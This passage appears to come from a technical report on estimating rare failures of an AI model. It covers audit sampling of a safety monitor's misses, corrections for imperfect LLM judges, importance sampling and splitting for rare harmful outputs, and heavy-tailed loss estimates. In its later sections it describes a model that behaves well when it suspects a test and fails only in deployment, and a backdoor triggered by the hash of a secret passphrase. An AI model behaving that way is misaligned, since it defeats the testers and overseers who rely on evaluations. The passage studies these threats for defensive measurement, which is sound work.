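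The variance is lowest when the number of labels in each band is proportional to the band's size times the standard deviation of its labels. In this example, 72% of the labels would go to the lowest band. The operator does not know the standard deviations in advance, so Wei and colleagues estimate them from a small pilot sample in each band. They add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot, so that a band still gets labels if its pilot contains no harmful items. In their test on toxic comments, the best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. But about 4% of the unflagged comments in that test were toxic, roughly 80,000 times the share of misses in the hypothetical traffic.

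Importance sampling dispenses with bands and gives each request its own chance of selection. If a single draw picks request i with probability q_i, and y_i is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, then n draws give

estimated misses = (1/n) Σ y_i/q_i

If the operator draws 100,000 requests uniformly from 9.99 million, each harmful request in the sample counts as about 100 misses. If the operator instead makes some requests 50 times as likely to be picked, each harmful one found among them counts as only about two, while one that was a tenth as likely to be picked counts as about 1,000.

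Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which had been running for over a year. The chance of picking an item is proportional to

views × (s^γ + ε)

where s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, γ controls how strongly the score counts, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the score with γ = 1 multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas.

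A sample with more violations can give a worse estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues with a base rate of 0.5% and 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 almost quadrupled the share of violations in the sample and narrowed the 95% interval by 46%, as much as using about 3.4 times as many labels would. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very small chances of selection, and therefore very large weights, dominated each estimate. At γ = 1, less informative scores widened the intervals by up to 63% but did not bias the results.

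*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratified sampling with importance sampling. The method divides the data into bands, gives each band labels in proportion to its size, and then uses scores to choose items within each band. On a proprietary data set with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 3,200 random ones, compared with about 2,100 for importance sampling alone. With 2,500 labels, the combination had a smaller advantage over random sampling and did slightly worse than importance sampling alone. On a small breast cancer data set, the scores matched the errors so badly that importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding bands made it better than random sampling.

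Savings of this size help when the error rate is around 0.44%, but the hypothetical misses in the unflagged traffic are almost 9,000 times rarer. Even a tenfold saving would raise the expected number of misses in the operator's audit only from 0.05 to 0.5.

### Misses with low scores

These designs all rely on a score, and the most natural score comes from the monitor that made the mistakes. If the monitor fails to recognise a harmful request at all, it gives the request a score near zero. Score-based sampling is then less likely to pick that request than a random audit would be.

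Some methods exclude such cases. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) estimated the performance of image classifiers on rare categories with up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods, partly by sampling only the highest-scored images. At first, it sampled from about six times as many images as the classifier had marked positive. The paper acknowledges that this can undersample false negatives, and accepts a small bias to get a much less noisy overall score. In the hypothetical deployment, the same rule would begin with the top 60,000 of 10 million requests. That bias is harder to accept for an operator who wants to count misses, because the excluded requests may contain them.

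Marchant and Rubinstein update the selection probabilities after each batch of labels, so that a poor initial score matters less. In their experiments, this matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven test cases. But the method can't shift sampling toward unexpected places until it has found some harmful requests there, and with five misses in ten million requests, it may find none.

A score from a different source could help more. Sandoval and Topcu compared probes that read the classifier's internal state with probes that saw only its confidence score. The internal-state probes recovered more of the missed harmful items in all twelve comparisons, by 9 to 49 percentage points, because the classifier tended to give those items confident "safe" scores. An operator could use such a probe to choose which requests people read, but training it would require labelled misses, and the operator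 has very few.

A simple safeguard is to make some of the draws uniform. If half of the 100,000 draws are uniform, no single request can count as more than about 200 misses. The uniform draws also give the operator an upper limit on misses that does not depend on any score, but if those draws find no misses, the limit is still 600 a month.

### Labels from an imperfect judge

Human labelling is expensive, so an operator may use a language model instead. Dobi and colleagues say that this cut the cost of labelling at Pinterest more than tenfold and the time about fifteenfold. The hypothetical operator might be able to have a model check all 9.99 million unflagged requests instead of sampling them, but it would then have to allow for the model's mistakes.

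The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless requests that it labels harmless. The rate of harm that it reports mixes correct detections with false alarms:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

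true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Dobi and colleagues work through an example in which 0.1% of content is violating, and the judge correctly flags 90% of it and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The judge therefore flags about 0.19% of all content, almost twice the true violation rate. Putting that figure into the formula with the correct sensitivity and specificity gives back 0.1%.

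The same judge would be nearly useless for counting the hypothetical misses. On 9.99 million unflagged requests, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 10,000 spurious misses beside the 5 real ones, so the reported rate is about 2,000 times too high. The formula is still correct, but it subtracts two almost equal numbers. Chance moves the number of spurious misses by about 100 in either direction from month to month. In almost half of all months, the judge would report fewer misses than the false-alarm rate predicts, and the formula would return a negative number.

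The operator does not know the judge's false-alarm rate exactly either. An error of one in a million in that rate shifts the estimate by about 11 misses. To reduce this uncertainty to about five misses, people would have to label almost 5 billion harmless requests, or about 41 years of traffic. Dobi and colleagues likewise conclude that the false-alarm rate matters most when violations are rare. They draw their validation items from the same weighted sample as the daily estimate, because a convenient test set can have different error rates. They normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the formula once false alarms reach about a tenth of the reported rate. In the hypothetical audit, false alarms make up almost all of the reported rate.

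Pinterest can use such a judge because violations there are much more common. Dobi and colleagues keep the rates confidential, but report that the system can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. Detecting changes that small requires hundreds of violations in each day's sample, by the usual formula.

Other ways of combining judge and human labels do not remove the difficulty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen formula with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's rate on a large sample and subtracts the average difference between judge and human labels on a smaller sample with both kinds of label. The paper proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. An improved version also chooses how much weight to give the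 judge's labels. For the hypothetical misses, the best weight is about 0.0005, where 1 would mean using the judge's labels in full. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the human labels, so the operator gains little over a random audit by people.

The judge is more useful for deciding what people should read. Checking its 10,000 or so reports would cost $50,000, a tenth as much as the random audit. At a sensitivity of 90%, the operator would find 4.5 of the 5 misses on average, and would not need to correct for false alarms because the people checking the reports would already have removed them.

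That leaves the requests that both the monitor and the judge miss. Ecologists use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many animals they have not seen, and the operator could do the same here. Suppose the judge recognises 86 of the monitor's 95 catches. If the two make mistakes independently, the judge should find about the same share of what the monitor missed. But if they learned from similar data, they may miss the same requests. If the judge found only one of the monitor's five misses, the operator would estimate that the monitor had missed about 1.1 requests in total, a miss rate of about 1% instead of the true 5%.

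The apparent miss rate could also change when an operator switches judges, even if the monitor and the traffic stay the same. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared several language models with a single human reviewer. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below the reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above it.

### A judge that reports nothing

Rogan–Gladen also fails if the judge raises no flags. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

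When the reported rate is zero, the numerator of the formula is specificity minus one, which is zero or negative, so the corrected defect rate is at most zero, however many defects there are. If the gate's sensitivity is zero and its specificity is perfect, the denominator is also zero and the corrected rate is undefined.

The judge had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the customer's cart or the order confirmation step. The scoring sheet had no category for such faults, and the judge marked down 113 of the 114 conversations for "brand voice". Neither the notes nor the scores could affect the gate, which the developers had connected only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Losses depend on the miss rate of the whole chain, up to the point where someone or something stops the harm. Testing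 the judge alone would have made this chain look much better than it was.

The correction can be large even when a gate reports some defects. Zhang and colleagues give an illustrative estimate that a reported rate of 10% would imply a true rate of between 29% and 56% if the gate caught about a fifth of defects. The formula requires the share of individual failures the gate catches, but they had measured how many recurring problems it caught, and they had not measured its specificity. The test conversations also came from a script that produced a disproportionate number of complicated orders, on which the gate was weakest, so the results do not give a defect rate for ordinary customers.

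The human reviews were imperfect too. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations independently. One flagged 15 and the other 9, but both flagged only 8 of the same conversations. In most of the disagreements, one reviewer had overlooked a real defect. If the hypothetical operator's reviewers recognised only 8 in every 15 harmful requests, a random audit of 100,000 requests that found nothing would be consistent with up to about 560 misses a month instead of 300.

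## Sampling failures too rare to observe directly

An audit can only count the failures that turn up in its sample. If a system fails with probability p, then n random samples contain about np failures, and chance moves that number by about its square root in either direction. The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore about 1/√(np). To bring it down to 10%, the operator has to see about 100 failures, which takes

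n = 100/p

samples. For a probability of 1 in 100,000 this comes to 10 million, a figure that both Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use to show why plain sampling is impractical.

In the hypothetical deployment, 1 in 100,000 requests fails, so the operator would have to review a month's traffic, at a cost of $50 million, to observe enough failures directly. Failures that also get past the monitor are 20 times rarer, so observing enough of them would take 200 million requests. The main alternatives to direct sampling make failures more common than in real use and then correct for the change. These methods still need thousands of samples, so in practice an automatic judge has to identify the failures, and its mistakes carry over into the estimate.

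A language model's output is partly random, so failures can be rare in two ways. A base rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every request has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, or that one request in 100,000 always gets one. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, and the base rate is the average elicitation probability over real traffic. The operator can sample many answers to almost any request if every request carries a small risk, but has to find the risky requests if a few carry all of it.

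### Importance sampling

The operator has already met importance sampling as a way to choose which logged requests people should read. The same idea works for generating new cases. Let p(x) be the probability of a case x in real use, where x could be a request, an answer or both, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. The operator draws from a different distribution q, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

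P(failure) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q in which each failure counts with a weight of w(x) = p(x)/q(x). With n draws, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) h(x_i)

This is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can happen under p.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the proposal produces a failure one time in ten. If all failures have the same weight, that weight is 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001. A thousand draws contain about 100 failures, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Its relative error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need 10 million draws to match that.

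In practice, the weights are uneven, which wastes draws. Statisticians measure the waste with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If 99 failures have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the 100 failures have an effective sample size of about four.

Language models make this worse because they write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is a product of one ratio per token, and small differences compound. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 5% of the actual sample size for 300-token answers and less than 0.01% for 1,000-token answers.

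The ideal proposal would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability in real use. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one draw would be enough. But the operator would need to know that probability already to build the proposal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, approximate it with an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They can use the copy for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest, so that all later probability ratios are exactly 1. They can also blend the original's token probabilities into the copy's. They then use some of the test queries to search for the combination of settings closest to the ideal.

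An operator could use the same draws to test a monitor. Suppose the altered copy writes 1,000 harmful answers and the monitor misses 50 of them. Counting every answer equally, as with ordinary planted cases, gives a miss rate of 5%. But if each missed answer has three times the weight of each caught one, because the original model is more likely to write it, the miss rate in real use is 150/1,100, or about 14%. The weights correct for the wrong mix of answers in a planted set, but not for the wrong mix of requests.

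### Multilevel splitting

Splitting approaches a rare event in stages instead. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), an introduction for engineers, uses coin flips as an example. A long run of heads is rare, but it consists of a series of events that are each quite likely once the previous one has happened. If each event F_k lies inside the one before it, and F_m is the failure itself, then

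P(F_m) = P(F_1) × P(F_2 | F_1) × … × P(F_m | F_(m−1))

Five levels with a conditional probability of 0.1 each give 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

The levels come from a score that rates how close a case is to failure. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 100 and a case fails at 100. The operator draws 20,000 cases and finds that a tenth of them score above 40. It discards the other 18,000, copies the 2,000 survivors until it has 20,000 cases again, and makes random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that would lower a score to 40 or below. If it chooses the changes correctly, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, the result is a representative sample of the real-use cases that score above 40. A tenth of these might score above 60, and the operator repeats the procedure with that threshold. After four thresholds, a tenth of the remaining cases are failures, and the estimated probability of failure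 is the product of the five shares.

Wang and colleagues count about 100,000 samples for this, a hundredth of what plain sampling needs. If the 20,000 cases at each level were independent, each level would add 0.9/(0.1 × 20,000) to the relative variance, and the final relative error would be just under 5%. In practice, many cases descend from the same survivor, so the error is larger.

A structural engineer can measure how close a beam is to breaking, but it is much less clear how close a harmless answer is to being harmful. Wang and colleagues score this closeness using the internal state of Llama-Guard-3, measuring how far an answer lies in the direction of known failures.

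Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply splitting to partial answers. The original model writes every token. At set points, the method sorts the partial answers into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations, so a group with few members gets extra copies. The continuations divide the group's weight, so if a group contains one partial answer with a weight of 0.001 and gets ten continuations, each carries 0.0001. Because the total weight stays the same, the estimate is correct on average with any grouping, but a bad grouping makes it noisier.

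### Savings on language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem for language models and built the first benchmark for it. Their models are tiny, with one, two or four layers, and always output the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness is in the input. Each input is a string of independently drawn tokens from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. The rare event is the model outputting one particular token next.

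Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling would usually find nothing in that many runs. They tried two kinds of importance sampling. One raises the probability of each input token according to its average effect on the target's score, treating each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The random walk did better on the larger models, and both methods beat activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability from the model's internal state without searching for a failing input.

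Kim and colleagues also sample inputs, using school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers. They count a failure when the majority of several answers is wrong. Failures clustered heavily around certain values. In one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. Their method draws problems, shifts the sampling towards the values that appear in failures, and repeats this ten times before making the final estimate.

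In most cases the method needed less than half as many runs as uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with a vote among 16 answers. With eight answers the reduction on the same template was less than threefold, and with four there was almost none. A larger vote filters out random errors and leaves those that a particular input causes every time, which are easier to target.

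The lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues quote is about 1 in 4,000, although the "five nines" in their title means 1 in 100,000. They left out model-template pairs with too few failures for a reliable estimate. The method also needs some failures to get started, because a round without any leaves the sampling distribution unchanged. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 draws would find no failures about 90% of the time.

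Angell and colleagues hold the input fixed and estimate the probability that it elicits a harmful answer. They put 313 harmful queries from a public benchmark to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A test with one answer per query would have missed nearly all of these queries. Importance sampling matched the estimates from plain random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and Angell and colleagues say that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

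That last claim is hard to check against their reference of 10,000 plain samples per query, which would contain one failure on average at that rate. They also exclude queries with no failures in the reference samples. This removes about 37% of the queries whose true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, and the reference estimates for the rest are on average 58% too high. A query with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000 stays in the comparison only if its samples include a failure, so its reference estimate is at least ten times too high.

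Checking an estimate of a rare event requires the sampling that these methods are meant to avoid. The table shows how many failures each reference would contain at the lowest probability it covers (for Angell and colleagues, at the rate in their claim).

| Study | Probability | Plain samples in the reference | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 1 in 1 billion | 4.3 billion | 4 |
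| Angell and colleagues | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Kim and colleagues | about 1 in 4,000 | 1 billion, redrawn from stored answers | about 250,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | about 1 in 81,000 | 1 million | 13 |

Liu and colleagues tested their method on toxic endings to a children's story, written by a model with 33 million parameters. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the method matched plain sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping the partial answers by toxicity score alone matched plain sampling with only 0.4 times as many samples, and grouping them at random matched it with 0.2 times as many, so a bad grouping made the method worse than plain sampling.

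A single run is still unreliable, even with a 2.2-fold saving. Estimates from that best version had a standard deviation of about 160% of the true probability, compared with about 240% for plain sampling. The average of 40 runs came within 4% of the reference, but chance alone would move that average by about 25% and the reference by 28%.

Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this task. Its estimates varied about as much as those from plain sampling with 0.6 times as many samples. Forty runs measure this spread only roughly, but the result is far from the 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples on the original task, and an operator shouldn't assume that a published reduction will carry over to a new system. On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues' method had errors of 14% to 26% across three categories of harm, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. Those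 events had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which are high enough to estimate by plain sampling.

Wang and colleagues estimate how often a whole population of users gets a harmful answer if a given share of them are attackers. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The event is rare because they multiply the attack success rate, which was between 5% and 25%, by the share of attackers. For example, a success rate of 10% with one attacker per 1,000 users gives a rate of 1 in 10,000. The calculation takes the share of attackers as given and assumes that other users add almost nothing to the rate. When they moved to a different style of attack without recalibrating, the error rose to about 42%.

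The proven guarantee for these estimates limits only overestimates. With 95% confidence, an estimate is at most 20 times the probability it targets. It could still be far too low, which is the error that would lead an operator to accept a dangerous deployment.

### Failures that the proposal never produces

Importance sampling can give an estimate that is much too low but looks very precise. Suppose the assistant has two kinds of failure. Kind A has a probability of 2 in a million and kind B has a probability of 8 in a million, which add up to the base rate of 1 in 100,000. The operator builds its proposal from known examples of kind A. The proposal produces A one time in ten and never produces B.

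In 10,000 draws, the operator sees about 1,000 failures. If their weights are even, the estimate is 2 in a million, with a relative standard error of 3% and a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 2.1 in a million, but the true rate is 10 in a million. The loss calculation would then use 20 harmful requests a month instead of 100, and put the expected annual loss at $360,000 instead of $1.8 million. As with planted cases that leave out one kind of harm, more draws would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the true rate.

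Liu and colleagues show how this happens when the definition of a failure changes. They set up several methods for a strict definition of toxic stories, then reused the same samples to estimate the probability under a looser one. The reference probability rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from two proposal-based methods, including Angell and colleagues', had been within 8% of the reference under the strict definition but were about 60% too low under the looser one. Both methods had concentrated on stories that met the strict definition and produced too few of the newly included ones. Liu and colleagues' own method draws every token from the original model, and its estimates stayed within about 14% of the reference. They also prove that an ideal proposal for the old definition never produces the added failures, so tailoring a proposal more closely to known failures can make it miss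 more of the others.

The operator can again mix in some ordinary samples, as Angell and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both do in some form. If ordinary samples make up a tenth of the draws, the estimate is correct on average and no weight exceeds 10. But with 10,000 draws per run, fewer than one run in 100 would include a failure of kind B. The other runs give the same low estimate as before. In a run that includes one such failure, it adds 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, a hundred times the true total. The operator would need nearly 4 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing kind B at least once.

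The average weight over all draws, including harmless ones, would not help detect the problem either. It should be 1, and a much lower value would mean that the proposal undersamples a large part of normal behaviour. But kind B makes up only 8 millionths of normal behaviour, so leaving it out changes the average by far less than chance does.

A more useful check is to take failures that the operator found in some other way, such as through complaints, and calculate p(x)/q(x) for each. If the ratio is far higher than any weight in the sample, the proposal would almost never have produced that failure. The operator can also build several proposals from different sets of known failures and see whether their estimates agree. Neither check can reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

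Very small estimates are especially suspect. Angell and colleagues estimate an elicitation probability of 5 in a trillion for one query to Microsoft's Phi-4, but 1.5 in 1,000 for a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning. A few thousand plain samples can confirm the higher estimate. The lower one means that the altered copy wrote harmful answers that the original would hardly ever write. The original may be extremely safe with that exact wording, or it may have other harmful answers that the copy seldom writes. In either case, an operator needs to average over the ways users phrase a request, since a few wordings may account for most of the risk.

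Splitting can miss failures for a similar reason. If cases that lead to kind B have low scores until just before the failure, the procedure discards most of them at the first threshold. The estimates may still be right on average over many runs, but most of them will be too low.

### Scoring an estimate

Sometimes a method finds no failures and returns an estimate of exactly zero. As after a clean test, this does not justify expecting no losses, and the operator can instead use an upper limit on the failure probability. If a tenth of the n draws come from the original distribution, the rule of three gives a limit of 30/n.

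Zeros also make it hard to compare methods. Squared error is no help because it barely distinguishes between small numbers. If the truth is 1 in 1 billion, an estimate of 1 in 10 million is a hundred times too high, but its squared error is only about 10⁻¹⁴. Wu and Hilton therefore use a score called the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability r and the estimate s:

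r/s − ln(r/s) − 1

This is infinite when s is zero. To avoid that, they pass every estimate through a fitted formula that adds a small constant. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody has outside a benchmark. They propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

r^(a−2) × ∫ (t − r)(t + c)^(−a) dt, with t running from r to s

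The integral adds up the distance from the truth at every value between r and s. A larger exponent a gives more weight to values near zero and so penalises underestimates more. The small constant c keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes the loss from a tenfold error about the same for a 1-in-100,000 event as for a 1-in-1-billion event. The loss is also proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual best estimate.

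The table gives the loss for some typical errors. Only the last row includes c, which is set to 1% of the true probability.

| Estimate | a = 1.5 | a = 2 (Itakura–Saito) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |
| Zero | 16 | 95 |

With this choice of c, an estimate of zero is penalized about as much as an estimate that is 100 times too low. A smaller c increases the penalty for zeros. In one of Parulekar and Liu's comparisons with a = 2, c was about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The penalty for a zero is then about 3,000 if the true probability is 1 in 1 billion and about 30 million if it is 1 in 100,000, so a few zeros for the more common events can determine a method's average penalty.

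The choice of a can also change which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu tested their own splitting method on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. At a = 1.5, it had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. At a = 2, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, and the loss penalizes overestimates only lightly at that setting.

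An operator deciding whether to deploy may well worry more about underestimates than overestimates. An estimate that is ten times too low makes an expected annual loss of $1.8 million look like $180,000, while one that is ten times too high leads to unnecessary precautions. But an estimator that tends to overestimate gives a safety margin of unknown size, and Parulekar and Liu find that the overestimation grows as events become rarer. The operator would do better to use the less biased estimate and add a margin it chooses itself.

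### Estimating without a failing example

Activation extrapolation did worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, but ARC's researchers are more interested in it because it does not depend on finding a failure. The last step of a language model turns a list of numbers, the final activation, into a score for every possible next token. Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method records this activation for n random inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. If the two parts are also independent, the method can estimate probabilities far below 1/n even when none of the n inputs produces that token.

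Wu and Hilton illustrate the appeal of estimating a probability without finding an example with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would return an estimate of zero. But if we treat the output as random, the probability is about 2⁻²⁵⁶. ARC hopes to do something similar for neural networks by calculating how probabilities pass through the network and treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to.

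The strongest motivation for this is a model that behaves well whenever its input suggests a test and causes a catastrophe only in real use. Testers might never write an input that triggers the catastrophe. Wu and Hilton suggest defining an input distribution so broad that it gives at least a tiny probability to any input the model could receive in deployment, then estimating the probability of catastrophe over that distribution. Catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident, or the broad distribution would produce false alarms.

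Developers could also use a good estimate to help make the model safer, by training the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause failures and train on them. With an estimate based on the model's internals, training could also reduce failures that nobody has found.

Calculation can outperform plain sampling on wide networks with random weights, including on some low-probability events, according to Parulekar and Liu's description of 2026 work by Wilson Wu, Hilton and others. However, training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and an assumption of independence may fail when that structure is present. Parulekar and Liu point out that uncorrelated parts of an activation can still depend on each other, and they attribute the overestimates of Wu and Hilton's method to this dependence.

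The paper's own splitting method also works on activations, using a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to real activations. This makes the assumption explicit but doesn't remove it. On some inputs, the fitted distribution had the wrong tail and the estimates were far too low. The sampler can also reach extreme activations that no text would produce, and it would then count failures that cannot happen.

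Estimating how often a deployed assistant gives harmful answers would be much harder than these experiments. All the tests on this benchmark use models with at most four layers, inputs of independent tokens, and a single output token. A harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each dependent on the ones before it. "Harmful" also needs a formal definition. Wu and Hilton suggest defining it by another model's classification, but the calculation would then have to track probabilities through that model too.

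Even a much better method may be unable to detect a deliberately hidden trigger. For example, a model might do harm only when the SHA-256 hash of its input matches a stored value. If the stored value is random, treating the hash function as random gives a sensible estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of harm. But if someone computed the stored value from a secret passphrase, and that passphrase is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely inputs, the true probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 2¹⁵⁶ times the estimate. Random inputs would almost never trigger the harm in either case, but a person who knows the passphrase can trigger it every time.

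No one can tell the two cases apart from the model's weights without finding the passphrase, and the method was supposed to make that search unnecessary. It is unclear whether ordinary training ever produces anything so well hidden. An estimator could allow for the possibility by assuming, say, a 1% chance that a stored value hides a real trigger, but that assumption would determine almost the whole estimate.

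## How bad a missed failure can be

So far, the cost of a missed failure has been assumed to follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10,000 and a tail index α of 1.5. An operator with enough recorded losses can estimate α from them. Otherwise, the operator has to borrow a distribution from elsewhere, ask experts, or work out the worst the system could do.

### Fitting the tail

Charpentier and Flachaire warn that a Pareto curve may fit real losses only very far out, say above the 99.9% quantile, which is $1 million in the hypothetical deployment. The usual method therefore ignores the small losses. The operator chooses a threshold u, keeps only the losses above it, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution:

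P(X > x, given X > u) = [1 + (x − u)/σ]^(−α)

Here σ sets the scale, and the formula reduces to the ordinary Pareto when σ equals u. The reason for using this curve is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, published in the 1970s. For most heavy-tailed distributions, the distribution of losses above a threshold approaches a generalized Pareto as the threshold rises, whatever the smaller losses look like.

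If the threshold is high enough for the ordinary Pareto to fit, the operator can use a simpler formula, the Hill estimator. With k losses above u, the estimate is

α ≈ k / Σ ln(x_i/u)

and its standard error is about α/√k. The logarithms keep a single loss from taking over. Suppose 50 losses above $10,000 give an estimate of 1.5, and then a $1 billion loss arrives. The average loss jumps to almost $20 million, while the Hill estimate falls to 1.14, which implies a mean of about $83,000.

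The threshold matters a great deal. Suppose the costs follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10,000 and an α of 1.5, but with a σ of $30,000, so the true mean is $70,000. The operator has data on 1,000 losses, about 17 years' worth.

| Threshold | Losses above it | Typical Hill estimate | Standard error by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| $100,000 | 125 | 1.35 | 0.12 |
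| $1 million | 5 | 1.48 | 0.66 |

At the lowest threshold, the estimate looks very precise but is badly wrong, since an α of 0.83 would mean an infinite mean. At the highest, it is nearly right on average, but five losses are too few to use. Analysts usually plot the estimate against the threshold and look for a range where it levels off, but with a few dozen losses there may not be one.

### What 50 losses can show

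In the easier case, the costs are exactly Pareto above $10,000 and 50 losses give an estimate of 1.5 for α. The standard error is 1.5/√50, or 0.21, so the 95% interval for α runs from about 1.08 to 1.92. The mean cost of a miss is therefore between about $21,000 and about $130,000, and the expected annual loss from 60 misses is between $1.3 million and $7.7 million.

The upper figure is fragile in itself. An exact interval, from the chi-squared distribution, runs from 1.11 to 1.94, and its lower end implies a mean of $98,000 instead of $130,000. So a technical choice that moves α by 0.03 takes almost a quarter off the worst case. For small errors, the relative standard error of the mean is roughly

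1 / ((α − 1)√k)

At an α of 1.5, the operator needs 400 losses to bring this down to 10%, which takes almost seven years. At 1.2 it needs 2,500 losses, or 42 years.

These figures assume that the losses follow an ordinary Pareto distribution, and most of the Hill estimate's apparent precision comes from that assumption. If the operator has to estimate σ as well, the same 50 losses give a much less precise estimate of α. The standard error of 1/α is then about (1 + 1/α)/√k, and the 95% interval for α runs from 0.89 to 4.9. That range includes values for which the mean loss is infinite and values for which the tail is so light that million-dollar losses would hardly matter.

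### Why the average of past losses is usually too low

If an operator averages its losses instead of using the curve, the estimate will usually be too low, because most samples contain no very large loss. Over many repetitions, though, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out.

For Pareto losses with α between 1 and 2, the chance that the sample average falls below the true mean approaches 1/α as the sample grows. When α is 1.5, this limit is two thirds. With 60 losses, the chance is about 70%, and the typical average is around $26,000 when the true mean is $30,000. When α is 1.1, the limit is ten in eleven, and the typical average of 60 losses is around $45,000 when the true mean is $110,000. More data shrink the error, but an underestimate remains more likely than an overestimate.

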